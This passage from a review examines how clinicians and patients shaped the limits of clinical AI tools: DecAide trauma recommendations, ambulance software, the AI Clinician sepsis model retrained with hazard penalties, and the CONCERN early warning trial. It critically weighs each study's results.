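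Protocol lookup, the crews' favourite function, can turn into diagnosis. US ambulance crews follow written protocols, each for a particular problem. If a paramedic asks for the protocol on seizures in children, the software only has to find a document. If the software listens to the call and opens that protocol unprompted, it has made a diagnosis. One of the nine people who raised liability with Hou and colleagues described a similar case, in which the AI picks the wrong protocol and the crew member is still responsible. To respect the boundary, a developer could let the crew choose the protocol and have the software track the steps from there.

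That would probably help most with protocols that crews rarely use, such as those for children's medication. Hou and colleagues cite a simulated cardiac emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less of the case. Stress may therefore harm the handover and the written record more than familiar treatment, which is a good reason to provide the draft records that crews wanted.

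Their resistance to monitoring is harder to interpret. Only two of the 25 interviewees mentioned surveillance, and the uses the group suggested for AI included checking human work and supporting diagnosis. Hou and colleagues do not report how many people made each suggestion. The two studies may also contradict each other less than they appear to. A paramedic can want a second check on a dose before giving it and still object to a microphone that records every mistake for a manager to review. It is also easier to approve of "support for diagnosis" in an interview than to accept a screen that displays a diagnosis.

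Nearly all the equipment that the interviewees described already needs their eyes and hands, so speech would probably suit a new tool best, but the patient can hear it. A patient who hears a program ask about a possible stroke has, in effect, received a diagnosis from it. A screen avoids this but takes attention away from the patient, and one EMT did not want to talk to a patient while staring at a phone. An earpiece would keep what the software says private, though the crew member would still have to answer aloud. Neither study included patients, who could say which of these options they mind least.

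### How physicians shaped DecAide

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, examined the same boundary in trauma resuscitation, the first treatment of a critically injured patient in hospital. They worked with physicians at Children's National Hospital in Washington, which treats about 600 injured children a year in its resuscitation rooms. Their prototype display, DecAide, is designed to help physicians decide whether a child needs a blood transfusion and whether they need a neurosurgical procedure.

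The team first emailed a survey to 79 physicians. Nineteen replied, 17 from emergency medicine and two from surgery. Seventeen of the 19 thought the system should recommend interventions. Fifteen wanted the probability that the patient would receive the intervention, and 15 wanted the patient data behind the prediction. Only three asked how the developers had built the model, and three asked how well it performed. That is surprising, because physicians need to know how often a system is right to judge how much weight to give its advice.

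The researchers then interviewed nine emergency physicians for 30 minutes each. The physicians described how they make the two decisions, spent five minutes sketching a display and commented on mock-ups, which the team revised as the interviews went on. The physicians asked for a display that highlighted abnormal findings, showed changes over time and included little else, and the final version did all three.

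The interviewees wanted clear recommendations and the freedom to reject them. One physician said that a label such as "medium risk" would only make them ask whether the treatment was recommended. But interviewees worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with the system, especially if the hospital stored the system's advice in the patient's record. A designer can easily change a label, but the prototype could not protect a doctor who overrules the software, because that protection depends on the hospital, its insurer and ultimately the courts.

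The physicians had more influence over the display than over the project's purpose. They chose from a list of information types that the researchers had drawn up, and the researchers decided which two versions to compare. One version only synthesized information, adding vital signs and examination findings as they came in. The other also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation for each intervention at the end.

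### The experiment with 35 clinicians

Thirty-five clinicians from six US health systems took part online: 20 from surgery, 10 from emergency medicine and five from critical care. Each worked through 12 simulated cases based on real resuscitations. The team had looked for cases in which a statistical model put the child near the borderline for one of the interventions. For transfusion, two physicians judged from the records whether the child had needed blood, and the team dropped cases on which the two disagreed. For neurosurgery, the correct answer was whether the child had received it.

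A voice read out the ambulance report and then the examination findings, which took about 90 seconds on average. Participants could answer at any time until 30 seconds after the voice stopped, with a clock counting down on the screen. Three of their cases had no AI support, three had information synthesis, and six had both information synthesis and recommendations.

The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. Of the 12 recommendations assigned to each participant, nine were right and three were wrong, and the wrong ones always concerned borderline decisions. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how often. Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?* reports wrong recommendations for one in eight decisions, counting the same three mistakes over all 24 decisions, including the 12 without advice.

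One participant had technical problems, which left 34 people and 816 decisions. The percentages below come from Drexel University and the odds ratios from Mastrianni and colleagues.

| Support | Decisions | Correct | Odds ratio against no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 204 | 55.8% | |
| Information synthesis | 204 | 56.3% | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Information and recommendations | 408 | 64.4% | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |

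The odds of a correct decision (the number of correct decisions divided by the number of wrong ones) were 80% higher with information and recommendations than with no AI, after adjustment for case difficulty, the clinician's specialty and some other factors. This difference was statistically significant (odds ratio 1.80, p = 0.01). Information synthesis alone had no significant effect (p = 0.33).

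In the direct comparison of the two AI displays, recommendations did not work significantly better than information alone (odds ratio 1.44, confidence interval 0.96 to 2.14, p = 0.15). If clinicians are right 56% of the time with information alone, the interval corresponds to 55% to 73% with recommendations added, so recommendations might make no difference or a very large one. The best single estimate is a useful improvement of about eight or nine percentage points.

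Even the significant result is less secure than its p-value suggests, because its strength depends partly on statistical adjustment. Calculated directly from the percentages, the odds ratio against no AI is 1.43 rather than 1.80. A simple test of those percentages gives a p-value of about 0.04, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The adjustment is reasonable, since some cases were far harder than others.

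Neither display slowed the clinicians down. They ran out of time in only eight of the 816 decisions.

### What clinicians did with the recommendations

Many clinicians decided before the system gave its advice. They gave about half of their first answers after hearing the ambulance report and the first vital signs in the emergency department, but before the main examination findings. In 134 of the 408 decisions assigned a recommendation, they had answered and moved to the next case before the recommendation appeared.

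Clinicians had already given a wrong answer in 66 decisions when a correct recommendation appeared. They corrected 15 of these answers (23%) and left the rest unchanged. They had already given the right answer in 31 decisions when a wrong recommendation appeared, and they changed it in two (6%). In another 12 decisions, they gave their first answer after seeing a wrong recommendation, and half of those answers were right. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions with right and wrong recommendations.

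This experiment thus showed little sign of over-reliance. Clinicians were more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. But the numbers were small, the participants were trained for these decisions, and they had just been warned that the system could be wrong. People who have seen a system give good advice for six months may check it less carefully.

Mastrianni and colleagues think the recommendations often prompted clinicians to stop and reconsider. An emergency physician reported this effect and found the pause useful even when the AI was wrong. But such pauses seem to explain only part of the improvement. After a recommendation appeared, clinicians switched from a wrong to a right answer in 16 decisions, including one where the AI's advice was wrong. That is 4% of the 408 decisions, less than half of the 8.6-point gap between this condition and no AI. Advice may also have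 improved some of the answers that clinicians had not yet given when it appeared, but there were probably too few of these to account for the rest of the gap.

Another comparison suggests the same thing. The two AI displays worked identically while the voice was still reading out the case, yet final answers given in that period were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in cases with information alone. Some of this difference arises because the early answers exclude those of clinicians who later corrected a mistake. Knowing that the system would soon recommend a treatment for the same case may also have made people more careful. Chance and remaining differences between the cases could account for the rest, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment before basing policy on it.

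### Preference and measured performance

Clinicians' opinions of the displays only partly matched their results. They ranked both displays as more effective than no AI, although information alone had changed their accuracy by only about one decision in 204. Overall, they preferred information with recommendations to no support, and they also performed better with that display.

The average obscures a split between the 18 participants who said they had considered the recommendations and the 12 who said they had ignored them. One surgeon knew how colleagues had trained and trusted them for that reason, but had no such knowledge of the AI. This objection was hard to foresee from the survey, in which very few physicians had asked for details of the model's development. People seem to notice the missing information once a machine disagrees with them, as the physicians who tested Google's g-AMIE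 noticed missing options only after working through cases.

Participants worried less about information synthesis, which one surgical resident expected to be "pretty objective". It may be less objective than they expect, because somebody has to choose which findings appear on the screen and which turn red. Without recommending anything, a display showing four normal vital signs can reassure a team that has not yet examined a child's abdomen. Mastrianni and colleagues acknowledge that their display left out information the team had not collected, and suggest showing such gaps. Even if the software were banned from making recommendations, it would still have considerable influence, possibly with less scrutiny.

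### The case for letting clinicians refuse recommendations

The strongest reason for clinicians to oppose AI treatment recommendations is responsibility. Suppose a display recommends a transfusion, but a resident decides that the child doesn't need one. If the child dies, a lawyer may find the recommendation in the record. The next resident may then order blood mainly to avoid blame. Mastrianni and colleagues describe how this would take authority away from clinicians but leave them with all the responsibility. Their experiment could not detect this effect because the cases were simulated and carried no risk of a lawsuit.

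It also tested people individually, but resuscitation is teamwork. At Children's National, a surgeon and an emergency physician lead together while others examine the child, take measurements and give drugs. Participants worried that a leader who overruled the AI might lose the team's trust. Overruling it may be especially hard for junior doctors. One surgical resident feared going against a system that had presumably learned from the best standard of care.

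*Beyond Decision Making* (Mastrianni, Kmetz-Cutrone and colleagues, 2025) examines agency in trauma teams, roughly who can act and decide. The researchers reviewed videos of 12 paediatric resuscitations and reanalysed 27 interviews with team members. They found that agency can shift within the team during an emergency. They also suggest that AI, like clinical practice guidelines, may influence how clinicians train and what they look for in a patient. A recommendation can thus matter even when the leader ignores it, because everyone else in the room has seen it.

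This can also help the patient. In the Michigan workshops, nurses thought that a list of suggested diagnoses would make it easier to question a physician's conclusion. A nurse who suspects internal bleeding might speak up sooner if it is on the list. Whether that counts as conflict or good teamwork probably depends on how the leader responds. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* opens with a similar scene, in which an operating team is divided over an AI's suggestion. Simulation would be a sensible place to practise handling such disagreements.

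Clinicians could lose skills over the longer term. Nine of the 25 ambulance clinicians raised concerns about over-reliance and loss of skill, particularly among less experienced colleagues. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment on nutrition decisions in which people learned from the AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation, but not when a recommendation followed their own decision. Nutrition decisions are very different from treating an injured child, so this is only weak evidence. But it suggests that a tool could improve decisions now and still leave doctors less skilled in the future.

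### The case against a ban

The patient suffers the consequences of a wrong decision. If the best estimate is right, banning AI treatment advice would lead to about eight more wrong decisions in every 100 as hard as those in the experiment. Clinicians' discomfort alone cannot justify that. They are entitled to fair treatment when they disagree with the AI, but a hospital can try to treat them fairly without removing the advice.

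Clinicians also disagree with each other. The ambulance crews resisted diagnoses, while 17 of the 19 surveyed physicians wanted recommended interventions. In the experiment, 12 of the 35 participants ignored the recommendations and 18 considered them, so a hospital that banned recommendations because some people ignore them would also take them away from people who consider them. Those who dislike the advice can keep ignoring it, provided that doing so has no downside for them.

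Clinicians should have most of the say over that condition. Mastrianni and colleagues recommend clear policies on authority and liability, written with the people who will make the decisions. Such a policy could state that disagreeing with the AI is not in itself evidence of a mistake, and specify who may see stored recommendations. It would not bind a court, but would determine how the hospital treats its own staff. Clinicians can also rule out particular recommendations instead of all of them, as some have done by defining hazards in sepsis treatment.

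US regulators have also taken a middle course: they share the clinicians' worry, but respond with oversight instead of a ban. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device. Under the new guidance, the FDA has become more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says that this leniency does not extend to software that predicts the risk of a time-critical event. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency reasons that clinicians may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation when time is critical. The FDA has not defined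 "time-critical", though a decision with a 30-second limit presumably qualifies.

### When advice should appear

Besides banning recommendations or showing them permanently, designers could change when they appear. The system in the experiment waited for all the information, and in a third of decisions the clinician had moved on before its recommendation appeared. Earlier advice would reach more people, but it would rest on less information and could lead the team to settle on a wrong idea. Mastrianni and colleagues cite research in which people without medical expertise, working under time pressure, decided faster and about as accurately when AI advice came before their own first answer. Experts may behave differently, because they start forming a judgement as soon as the ambulance report begins.

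The system could also help clinicians decide whether to wait. Suppose a child has a head injury and the team is considering neurosurgery before a CT scan. The display could estimate how long the scan will take, how likely it is to change the decision and how the child's condition may change in the meantime. This would give the team information for its decision without choosing the treatment. Mastrianni and colleagues propose this kind of support but did not test it.

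The evidence favours testing AI recommendations further in trauma rooms over banning them. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 56% and 65% would need about 460 decisions in each condition, and more if answers from the same person or on the same case tend to agree. It should use whole teams and a real model, and tell participants that the hospital will keep the advice on record, so that the trial can detect any effect of fear of liability.

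For now, the boundary that ambulance crews set deserves more deference. All the hospitals in the DecAide experiment were top-level trauma centres, and every simulated case came with a complete and accurate report. Crews often lack accurate reports and have few colleagues to consult. Seven of the 25 people Hou and colleagues interviewed worried about technical reliability, including lost connections in rural areas. Results from trauma rooms are weak evidence of whether a diagnosis on an ambulance tablet would help. Tools that look up protocols and draft records can go ahead while researchers test this.

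### The missing patients

Neither the ambulance workshops nor the DecAide project included patients or the parents of injured children. Their absence matters for judging the harm of errors as well as for choosing between a voice and a screen. The experiment treated all wrong decisions as equally bad, but an unnecessary transfusion and a missed one cause different harms.

Suppose 100 children come in and 50 of them need blood. Without AI, the team misses 14 of those and gives 30 other children blood they don't need, so 56 decisions are right. With AI recommendations, it misses 24 but gives blood needlessly to only 12, so 64 are right. If a missed transfusion is three times as harmful as an unnecessary one, total harm rises from 72 units to 84 even though accuracy improves. These figures are invented, and the real mix of errors may well have been less harmful. Clinicians know the medical consequences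 of each error best, but parents and former patients could help decide how much worse one is than the other. They could also say whether a family should learn afterwards that the doctors rejected the AI's recommendation.

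## Sepsis and deterioration: clinicians' knowledge built into hospital models

The physicians who shaped DecAide worked mainly on what a screen should show, and the AI behind it was simulated. In two other hospital projects, clinicians' knowledge went into the model itself, and researchers measured the effect. The AI Clinician recommends drug doses for sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. After its developers retrained it to avoid decisions that clinicians had defined as hazardous, it recommended about 6% fewer of them. CONCERN, an early warning system, estimates from nurses' record-keeping whether a patient is getting worse. In a large trial, patients were less likely to die in units that used it. Neither team reports involving patients in the design.

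### How the AI Clinician learns

Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors give fluids through a drip and, if that is not enough, vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little treatment can lead to organ failure and death, but too much fluid also damages organs, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. The right balance is still in dispute, as *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains, and over 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital.

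Researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the highest total score, or reward. Such programs usually learn by experimenting, but this one could not experiment on patients, so it learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the AI Clinician splits each patient's data into four-hour blocks and assigns each block to one of 750 states, or groups of similar data. It then chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

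The program gives each combination *a* in each state *s* a value, *Q*. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards,

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of [*r* + the highest *Q* available in the next state],

where *r* is the immediate reward. In the original model, *r* was zero until the end, when the program gained points if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and lost points if not. Nothing in this reward told the program that a particular dose was dangerous, except through the deaths in the records.

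### Four hazards and a penalty

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) added that information in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Over several rounds, expert clinicians drew on published research to define four hazardous decisions, each a clear case of giving too much or too little of one or both treatments. The team then counted how often clinicians had made these decisions in 984,269 data points from past patients.

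| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Low arterial pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
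| Normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The researchers retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. In a hypothetical example, a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 50, survival earns 100 points and death loses 100. Among similar patients in the records, 80% survived with almost no treatment and 74% survived with a low dose of vasopressor. Almost no treatment scores 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 100 = 60 and the vasopressor scores 48, so the original model would recommend almost no treatment. The penalty lowers the score for almost no treatment to 30, so the retrained model would recommend the vasopressor.

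Festor and colleagues found that clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients whose organs were working relatively well. Those patients were more likely to survive anyway, so withholding treatment could look beneficial to a program that uses real records.

On this scale, 30 points equal a difference of 15 percentage points in survival. If the untreated patients had survived 20 percentage points more often, the model would still recommend no treatment. The team chose 30 by trial and error because it was just large enough to change the model's recommendations. Clinicians had decided which decisions were hazardous, but the team does not report asking them or patients how much weight to give to avoiding those decisions.

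### A small reduction, measured on old records

Clinicians made one of the four hazardous decisions at 21,489 data points (2.2%). The original model recommended one at 20,079 and the retrained model at 18,929 (1.9%), so the penalty removed 1,150 hazardous recommendations, or 5.7% of the original model's total. Festor and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, 12%, which compares the retrained model with clinicians. The clinicians' counts in the table add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than the reported total, so one of the figures is probably a misprint, but this does not affect the 5.7%.

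The two models differ mainly in the penalty, so comparing them shows how one specified limit changes a system's behaviour. Few studies of clinical AI show this so directly. But the limit was weak, because a penalty makes a decision less likely to be recommended without ruling it out. The retrained model still recommended almost 19,000 decisions that its developers had labelled hazardous. Grouping patients into states may also have contributed to these recommendations. If patients with pressures of 53 and 58 fall into the same state, they get the same recommendation, even when it meets the definition of a hazard only for the first.

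A developer could instead block the four decisions by running a separate check on each recommendation, as g-AMIE's second model does for each message to a patient. That would bring the count to zero, but would also block some good treatment. For example, doctors sometimes keep blood pressure very high on purpose after a brain haemorrhage. Doctors also left low blood pressure untreated in more than half of cases, which suggests that the first definition includes many reasonable decisions as well as mistakes. Some of those patients were probably dying and no longer receiving active treatment, although the team had tried to exclude them. For a definition this broad, a block that doctors can override by giving a reason would be better than an absolute ban.

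The study also cannot show that the retrained model would help patients. Its estimated value was 90 points, against 99.5 for the original model and 0 for the clinicians. If survival scores 100 points and death scores -100, a value of 99.5 means that almost nobody dies, which is not credible for sepsis. The researchers had to estimate what would have happened under doses that doctors never gave, and such estimates can be badly wrong.

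### Later work on sepsis

Newer methods build in clinical limits more directly. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) sets minimum levels for oxygen saturation and urine output, and stops the model from recommending treatments in situations where its data make it unreliable. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores models on four physiological risks, using penalties that increase gradually. Its penalty for high blood pressure starts at a mean arterial pressure of 85, reaches 1 at 95 and peaks at 2 at 105. Under the 2022 rule, the penalty for a patient on the maximum vasopressor dose jumped from zero at 95 to the full 30 points at 96. A gradual penalty makes more sense where doctors agree on the danger but not on a threshold, though someone still has to choose where it starts.

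Even with better limits, it is still unclear whether these models should advise doctors at all. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) recounts criticism that early models recommended nonsensical actions and undertreated the sickest patients. It adds that models trained on today's records may never lead to better outcomes than clinicians achieve. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, finds that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment still comes from past records. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) lists a study on moving the AI Clinician to emergency departments that examined problems with missing data, the timing of measurements, uncertain diagnoses and variation in treatment.

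The Imperial team has since tested whether doctors would catch an unsafe recommendation. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients. The researchers wrote the AI advice themselves, making it safe for four patients and unsafe for two. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but this includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the treatment.

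These figures suggest that human review is a useful safeguard but also blocks many safe recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are unsafe. At the rates in the simulation, doctors would stop about 17 of the unsafe ones and 284 of the safe ones. The unsafe doses in the experiment were extreme and nobody was in a hurry, so doctors on a busy ward might miss more. The team has also registered a pilot at two London hospital trusts, listed by MedPath, that asks doctors whether they would change their prescription after seeing the AI's dose.

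### Nurses' worry as data

CONCERN uses clinicians' knowledge very differently. Worried nurses often act before any measurement looks alarming. They may take a patient's blood pressure at an unusual hour, withhold a scheduled drug or write an extra comment. Physicians seldom read these entries. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that counts such actions and accounts for their timing. It uses how often staff record a heart rate, not the rate itself. It also searches nursing notes for 21 topics, including chest pain, abnormal mental state and general concern.

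Nurses helped the team understand why some of these signals matter. For example, comments on oxygen saturation were strongly associated with deterioration. Nurses explained that they write these comments when they have to give a patient more and more oxygen to keep the reading normal. A system that used only the reading would miss the decline.

In the team's tests, a high CONCERN score was as informative about an event 48 hours later as high scores on two standard warning systems were about an event six hours later. The claim that CONCERN detects deterioration 42 hours earlier comes from this comparison. The 42-hour figure describes how well the scores separate groups of patients, so it does not mean that staff gain 42 hours with every patient.

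### How clinicians took part in CONCERN

The trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), calls the design process participatory. Nurses and physicians first discussed which features of existing tools they found useful. Focus groups then commented on early results and mock-ups, and in the last stage clinicians tried a working prototype. Seventeen nurses and six physicians used prototypes with six simulated patients.

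Experts helped choose the signals that went into the model, and the team adjusted the colour coding after feedback. To avoid tiring staff with alerts, the team set the thresholds so that only 2–3% of patients would be red and 20–25% yellow. The score appears as a coloured icon in the patient list, without interrupting staff, and a double click shows the reasons for the score.

Clinicians in the focus groups wanted a model they could understand. The protocol therefore specified logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and was also the easiest type of model to install at one of the hospital systems. The later trial report instead describes gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small rules and are much harder to follow. Clinicians could still see the factors behind each score.

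Participants also raised problems that a better screen would not solve. Nurses on a busy shift may enter several hours of measurements at once, which makes the timing misleading. Some clinicians feared that a system based on computer entries would draw staff further from the bedside. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher outside the project, told UCSF CODEX that charting habits differ between hospitals, units and even nurses on the same unit. Nurses who know how the score works may start charting more when they want a doctor's attention. That could make the warnings better or worse, depending on whether nurses do it only when they are worried about a patient.

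### The CONCERN trial

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested the system in four hospitals in two US health systems. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025. The researchers randomised 74 acute and intensive care units, half to display the score and half to continue usual care. They randomised whole units because nurses and doctors cannot easily ignore a warning for one patient after seeing it for another. Each site ran the trial for a year, and the analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

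| Outcome | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 0.91 (0.90 to 0.93) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

The adjusted risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN. By NEJM Journal Watch's calculation, that is one fewer death per 250 stays. Patients went home about 15 hours sooner. Rossetti and colleagues report this as an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but both the averages and the ratio in the table give 8.6%. The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, while cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

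Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by a quarter after adjustment. The researchers see this as part of the benefit, since patients who move earlier get treatment sooner. But a hospital also needs enough beds for these patients. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for the website JournalFeed, advises hospitals to expand intensive care before they adopt such a system.

The way the trial counted deaths makes the size of the benefit less certain. The analysis stopped at each patient's first serious event, so a patient who died after an unexpected transfer to intensive care counted as a transfer, not a death. More transfers could lower the number of recorded deaths without saving anyone. This probably explains only part of the result. The adjusted ratios imply roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than expected in the CONCERN group, so nearly all the additional transferred patients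 would have had to die to cancel the benefit. The CONCERN group also had less sepsis, so fewer of its later deaths went uncounted, which would make the benefit look smaller. Comparing all deaths, whatever happened first, would measure the benefit better.

### What caused the improvement

The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so it cannot show whether a warning system built without nurses would have saved as many lives. The training, the display and having another warning may all have helped. The nurses' contribution is a plausible explanation because earlier systems based on vital signs and laboratory tests have had mixed results, according to NEJM Journal Watch. But those systems ran in other hospitals with other displays.

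*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating that contribution. The researchers used records of 63,285 intensive care patients from 208 US hospitals to predict death or cardiac arrest at least 12 hours ahead. One model used a standard score based on vital signs and level of consciousness, another used only how often staff recorded observations, and a third used both. The researchers judged each model by its F-measure, which is high only if the model finds many of the patients who deteriorate and raises few false alarms. The F-measure was 0.16 for the standard score, 0.19 for the frequency of observations and 0.25 for the two combined.

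These results imply that, among 10,000 patients of whom 270 deteriorate, the standard score would find roughly 65 and raise about 475 false alarms. The combined model would find roughly 76 and raise about 215 false alarms. Nurses' behaviour seems to add information that the measurements lack, and the main benefit of including it is fewer false alarms.

The comparison somewhat favours the combined model, because the researchers trained it on these hospitals' data but used the standard score with a fixed threshold. A fairer comparison would have used a trained model with only vital signs. The study also uses nurses' knowledge only as data, so it doesn't test the effect of involving nurses in design. A company could count chart entries without speaking to a nurse, although it might not understand what an oxygen comment means.

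### What emergency and intensive care staff want

A survey at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta suggests that CONCERN's quiet icon suits clinicians better than the AI Clinician's recommended doses. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviewed 11. When asked where they wanted AI, 41 chose antibiotic selection and 26 chose predicting deterioration. Fewer chose the AI Clinician's two tasks, managing fluids (24) and vasopressors (18).

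Respondents trusted AI less with sicker patients. Three-quarters would trust it with a stable ward patient, 47% with a deteriorating one and 44% with a critically ill patient or an emergency patient without a diagnosis. Darla and colleagues therefore suggest introducing AI first for less urgent care. But when five of the interviewees worked through a case of septic shock, they saw little use for AI in routine first steps and were more open to it for difficult later decisions, such as choosing a vasopressor. Although five people cannot settle the matter, a hospital that starts with less urgent care may be introducing AI where clinicians need the least help.

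All 57 respondents considered transparency important, and interviewees insisted on being able to override the system. Ten of the 11 preferred an opt-in alert to an opt-out one. Eight also preferred an alert that did not mention AI, partly because they were tired of the term. This preference is in tension with their wish for transparency, and with the Toronto patients' wish to know what came from AI. A hospital could leave the AI label out of the alert's headline and show it, with the evidence, one click away.

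The alerts were mock-ups that differed in several ways at once, so the votes don't show which feature people liked. Several of the researchers also work on a trial of a similar alert. The study is a reasonable guide to what clinicians will object to, but it did not test whether the features they prefer lead to better decisions.

### Expert input and co-design

Expert input means that specialists supply knowledge developers need but, unlike participants in co-design, may have no say in what the system is for. Clinicians gave this kind of input when they defined the AI Clinician's hazards, because the team had already chosen the system's purpose. Festor and colleagues left the appraisal by bedside staff for later. Clinicians had more influence on CONCERN. Nurses and physicians helped shape the signals, the display and the choice of model, and nurses helped lead the project. But the researchers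 had already decided to build an early warning system from nurses' records. In Delgado and colleagues' terms, this was mostly consultation and inclusion.

Thousands of nurses also contribute to CONCERN through their charting, usually without deciding anything about it. They might want limits of their own. Nursing directors can see each unit's scores on a dashboard, so nurses could reasonably ask that nobody use charting patterns to judge individual performance.

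Patients' absence matters for both systems. The AI Clinician's reward counts only survival at 90 days, so a patient who survives with severe disability scores the same as one who recovers fully. Patients might want the reward to reflect that difference. In the CONCERN trial, ethics boards waived individual consent, which is common when researchers randomise whole units. With the early warning system, about two more patients per 1,000 stays had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and four fewer died. Most patients would probably accept that trade-off, but some might want a say before an early warning leads to their transfer.

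Patients and relatives also notice deterioration. Gleason points out that a relative who rushes out to find a nurse can affect CONCERN's score, but only if somebody then checks the patient and records it. The help button that Michigan patients drew on their waiting-room monitor would record such worry directly. *You Can't Be With Your Patients All the Time* reports interviews with both patients and staff about a wearable monitor, which shows that asking patients about such tools is feasible on a ward.

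## What the cases show about boundaries, and how much is due to co-design

Researchers measured what the AI Clinician and CONCERN did after clinicians' knowledge was added to the models, but few of the other projects reached that stage. The table compares the cases by who took part, which boundary they set or moved, and what happened to that boundary afterward. The Michigan project has two rows because its patients and staff met separately.

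| Case | Who took part | Stage | Boundary | Built? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED GOAL-AI | 11 emergency staff | Interviews before design | No diagnosis, prognosis or treatment advice (set by the developers) | Yes, through training and instructions | With 55 patients; one known false diagnosis |
| Heart failure discharge tool | 11 patients | During development | Result goes to the patient, in words; no unreliable predictions | Not by August 2026 | No |
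| Michigan, patients | 23 patients, 13 caregivers | Storyboards | Simplified readings; a nurse on call whatever the readings | No | No |
| Michigan, staff | 9 physicians, 8 nurses | Storyboards | Clinicians still make their own assessment | No | No |
| Toronto waiting-time app | 64 parents, 5 triage nurses | Before and during design | No display of the time already waited | App in use, apparently without this display | No published data on its effects |
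| Ambulance software | 26 paramedics and EMTs | Workshops and wireframes | No outputs that read as diagnoses | Wireframes only | Not in use |
| DecAide | 19 physicians surveyed, 9 interviewed | Display design | Recommendations allowed, with freedom to reject them | Prototype with simulated AI | 35 clinicians, simulated cases |
| AI Clinician | Expert clinicians | Retraining | Penalty for four hazardous decisions | Yes | Past records; 5.7% fewer hazardous recommendations |
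| CONCERN | Nurses and physicians | Choice of signals, display and model | Staff can see the reasons for a score | Yes | Large trial of the whole system |

No limit that patients or parents asked for meets the criteria in every column of the table. The Toronto app is the only working system in the table that patients or parents directly helped to shape, and its developers have published no data on whether it misleads families. The limits that researchers did measure came from clinicians (the AI Clinician's four hazards) or developers (ED GOAL-AI's ban on diagnosis).

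Most projects also involved people in only part of the work. None of the nine cases in the table meets the standard of Rehman and colleagues, who want patients to be partners from defining the problem through to governing the tool. The cases are therefore better evidence of what people ask for when consulted than of what full co-design can achieve.

### Who moved which boundary

Patients mostly changed who a tool is for and how it communicates. Heart failure patients redirected a risk score from doctors to themselves, Michigan patients wanted simpler readings and a way to call a nurse, and Toronto parents objected to a display of how long they had already waited. Clinicians mostly addressed what the software may output and who makes the decisions. Ambulance crews resisted diagnoses from the software, most trauma physicians wanted recommendations they could reject, and sepsis experts defined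 doses that the AI Clinician should avoid.

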